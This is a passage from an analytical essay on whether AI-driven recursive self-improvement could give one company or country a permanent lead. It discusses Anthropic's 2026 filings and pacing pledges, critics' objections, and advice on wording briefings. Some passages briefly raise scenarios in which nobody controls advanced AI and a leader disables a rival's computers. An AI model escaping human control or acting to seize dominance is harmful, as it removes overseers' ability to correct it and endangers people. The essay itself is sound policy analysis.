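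This is decent evidence that the claim shaped policy, but it has limits. The chip restrictions began in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so later alarm can't have caused them. The article's writer is also working on a paper about race rhetoric with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of such rhetoric. And officials can want a race without believing the claim. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near, yet the administration's 2025 AI plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". The administration wants to win it by selling American technology to as many countries as possible, which would be odd if it expected an intelligence explosion to decide everything.

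Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote, doesn't rule out a permanent lead at some point. As Transformer quotes him, the fiction is the story of two countries racing toward a decisive advantage, and he fears this story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

China's public plans support him so far. Its main AI program, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project either. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they are pursuing AGI, and a government could keep a secret program out of its published plans. But an American official who assumes China is already racing toward a permanent lead is going beyond the evidence.

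The prediction could become self-fulfilling by weakening the position of people in China who want safeguards. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's plan had made it much harder to argue for them.

Warnings about AI can encourage a race, just as sales pitches can. An early *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that "the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations", which helps AI companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* applies the argument to Amodei, who warns that AI will give its owners "unimaginable power" and cites that power as part of the reason his company must help the United States stay ahead of China. His premise could still be correct, but a reader who accepts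 it without knowing how rivals can close a lead has a strong reason to join the race.

### The dispute over Anthropic

In 2026 this argument became a public dispute about Anthropic. In its 2023 pitch deck, the company had promised investors a lead that nobody could close, and it is now among the closest to automating its own research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the company's own account of its progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also regularly tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

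In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. It calls recursive self-improvement "not inevitable" but thinks a stall is unlikely.

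In September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits that companies in democracies agree on together, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also promised that a coordinated slowdown would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

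Then Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. He also found that the company wouldn't slow down on its own, beyond letting in the evaluators.

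A week later Anthropic amended the filing. *Anthropic підійшов дуже близько до створення самозбудованого ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, translates the new passage. In it, Anthropic admits that it has failed to notice large accelerations in its own progress until after they happened, and may do so again. It also expects that it may soon meet its own policy's definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. The same amendment lists $895.4 billion of commitments to buy computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These commitments suggest that the company expects to keep competing for chips for years.

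#### What the critics say

On November 18 the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, publicized a statement against Anthropic. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists signatories including the psychologist Steven Pinker, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf. They want to reject Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses the company of warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". The institute also cites the nearly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, and says the company dropped an earlier promise to pause unsafe development.

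Anthropic is automating its research, and it says that the result could be catastrophic and that it may soon cross a threshold it set for itself. It also loosened its policy this year. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors continued.

Tegmark doesn't give the sentence that "competitive advantage" comes from. Mowshowitz's reading supports the gist, but he describes a company afraid of losing, and telling investors that is different from telling them it will win for good. The institute opens by claiming that "Experts agree" the pursuit of self-improvement will rapidly create systems nobody can control. That is too strong, because many experts think so but the field is divided.

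#### What Anthropic answers

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends his company's approach. He argues that a company that builds AI carefully and still succeeds gives its rivals reasons to copy its safety practices, since it attracts recruits and customers who care about them. He says this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a full stop to AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

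He also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September plan to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new plan, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that Claude needs six more generations after self-improvement takes off to reach the critical level of ability, in which case the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

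The formula shows roughly what Anthropic is giving up. If ability doubles every six months, a rival that keeps going gains 17% on a company that stops for six weeks. If it doubles every month, the rival gains a factor of 2.6. Google recently needed only four to six weeks to match an Anthropic model, so even a six-week pause could lose Anthropic its lead. The 14-day wait slows Anthropic less than it seems, because the previous model can keep doing research in the meantime. So the steps are a real commercial sacrifice and a small safety measure, and both sides have a point. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

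The two sides differ most over what happens to a careful company that falls behind. Neither side's argument requires a permanent lead. The critics fear that nobody will control the AI, and a temporary leader can cause that disaster as easily as a permanent one. Anthropic fears being second. Its paper on the United States and China in 2028 tells Americans "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up", which would be pointless advice if nobody could catch the leader. According to the table above, being three months behind is dangerous if takeoff is fast and a nuisance if it is slow. So Anthropic's reason for not stopping depends heavily on a fast takeoff, which would also leave it the least time to keep its AI under control.

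### Why leaving it out would be worse

Saying nothing about an intelligence explosion, to avoid encouraging a race, would leave governments unprepared for the parts of the claim that may be true. AI may well take over AI research, and progress may then speed up a great deal. Anthropic admits it noticed accelerations late, even with all its own data. A government that relies on public test scores would notice even later, and in the fast case a three-month delay would mean facing AI eight times as able as the AI it had planned for.

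Some people who expect self-improvement soon already want more disclosure. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how much AI tools speed up its work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

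Clark summarizes RAND's strategy paper as saying that acting alone might make sense for the United States if it could gain a decisive advantage and keep it. If no country can, none can use AI to dictate terms to the rest. Because nobody knows which is true, RAND recommends investing now to keep options open, including by learning what AI systems at home and abroad can do, informing decision-makers, and writing emergency plans. Officials can't do this if the people who brief them leave out the possibility of a lasting advantage for fear of how officials might act on it.

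Warnings about self-improvement don't have to lead to a race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* treats Anthropic's June account as a call for arms control among many countries. Stokel-Walker's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* describes it as a request that laboratories prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Both present the warning as one about speed and control. Adding that the winner will keep everything gives a government a reason to refuse the slowdown.

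So a writer should state the premises that have evidence behind them as plainly as possible, and attach the odds to the rest.

### Wording a finding

Claude writing most of Anthropic's code is evidence about whether AI is taking over AI research, but it has no bearing on whether others can copy the result, which requires separate evidence. A claim about a large lead is easier to judge when it states its premise, such as "if ability doubles every month," because the reader can then ask whether that will happen.

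**The lead should be given in months**, with the test it comes from, the date, and whether it is the backward or forward measure. Readers may think a lead described as "eight times as able" is permanent, but they know that three months will pass. If the capability ratio matters, it should appear next to the months and the doubling time.

**The answer should say who would control the result**, because "America wins" doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders own holds 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If Anthropic were first, those people would decide what to do with the lead, unless the government took it over. It is also possible that nobody would control it. The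 institute quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, which is about as high as the worried official's chance of a permanent lead.

An assessment should give the odds that the lead closes as a range, along with what would change them. In the three-month case, proof that a leader could disable a rival's computers and keep them disabled would lower those odds, and another theft of a leading model would raise them. An official who reads only that a lead "could be decisive" can't know whether to plan for a 3% chance of that or a 60% one.

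These rules make sentences longer. Transformer sums up the belief in Washington as the view that whichever country got to AGI first "would gain irreversible dominance". An adviser who wanted to brief a minister on the same danger could write this:

If AI takes over AI research, its abilities might double every month. A company three months ahead would then have AI about eight times as capable as its nearest rival's, but the rival would reach the same level three months later. The company could stay ahead for good only by using those months to disable the rival or seize something the rival can't replace, before anyone copied its work or stopped it. Allowing for the possibility that progress is slower, we think the chance of a permanent lead is 3% to 11%. The company's directors would decide how to use the AI, unless a government took over or the directors lost control of it.

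If there is room for only one sentence, the adviser could write that whoever first automates AI research might get a large advantage for a few months and then probably lose it.
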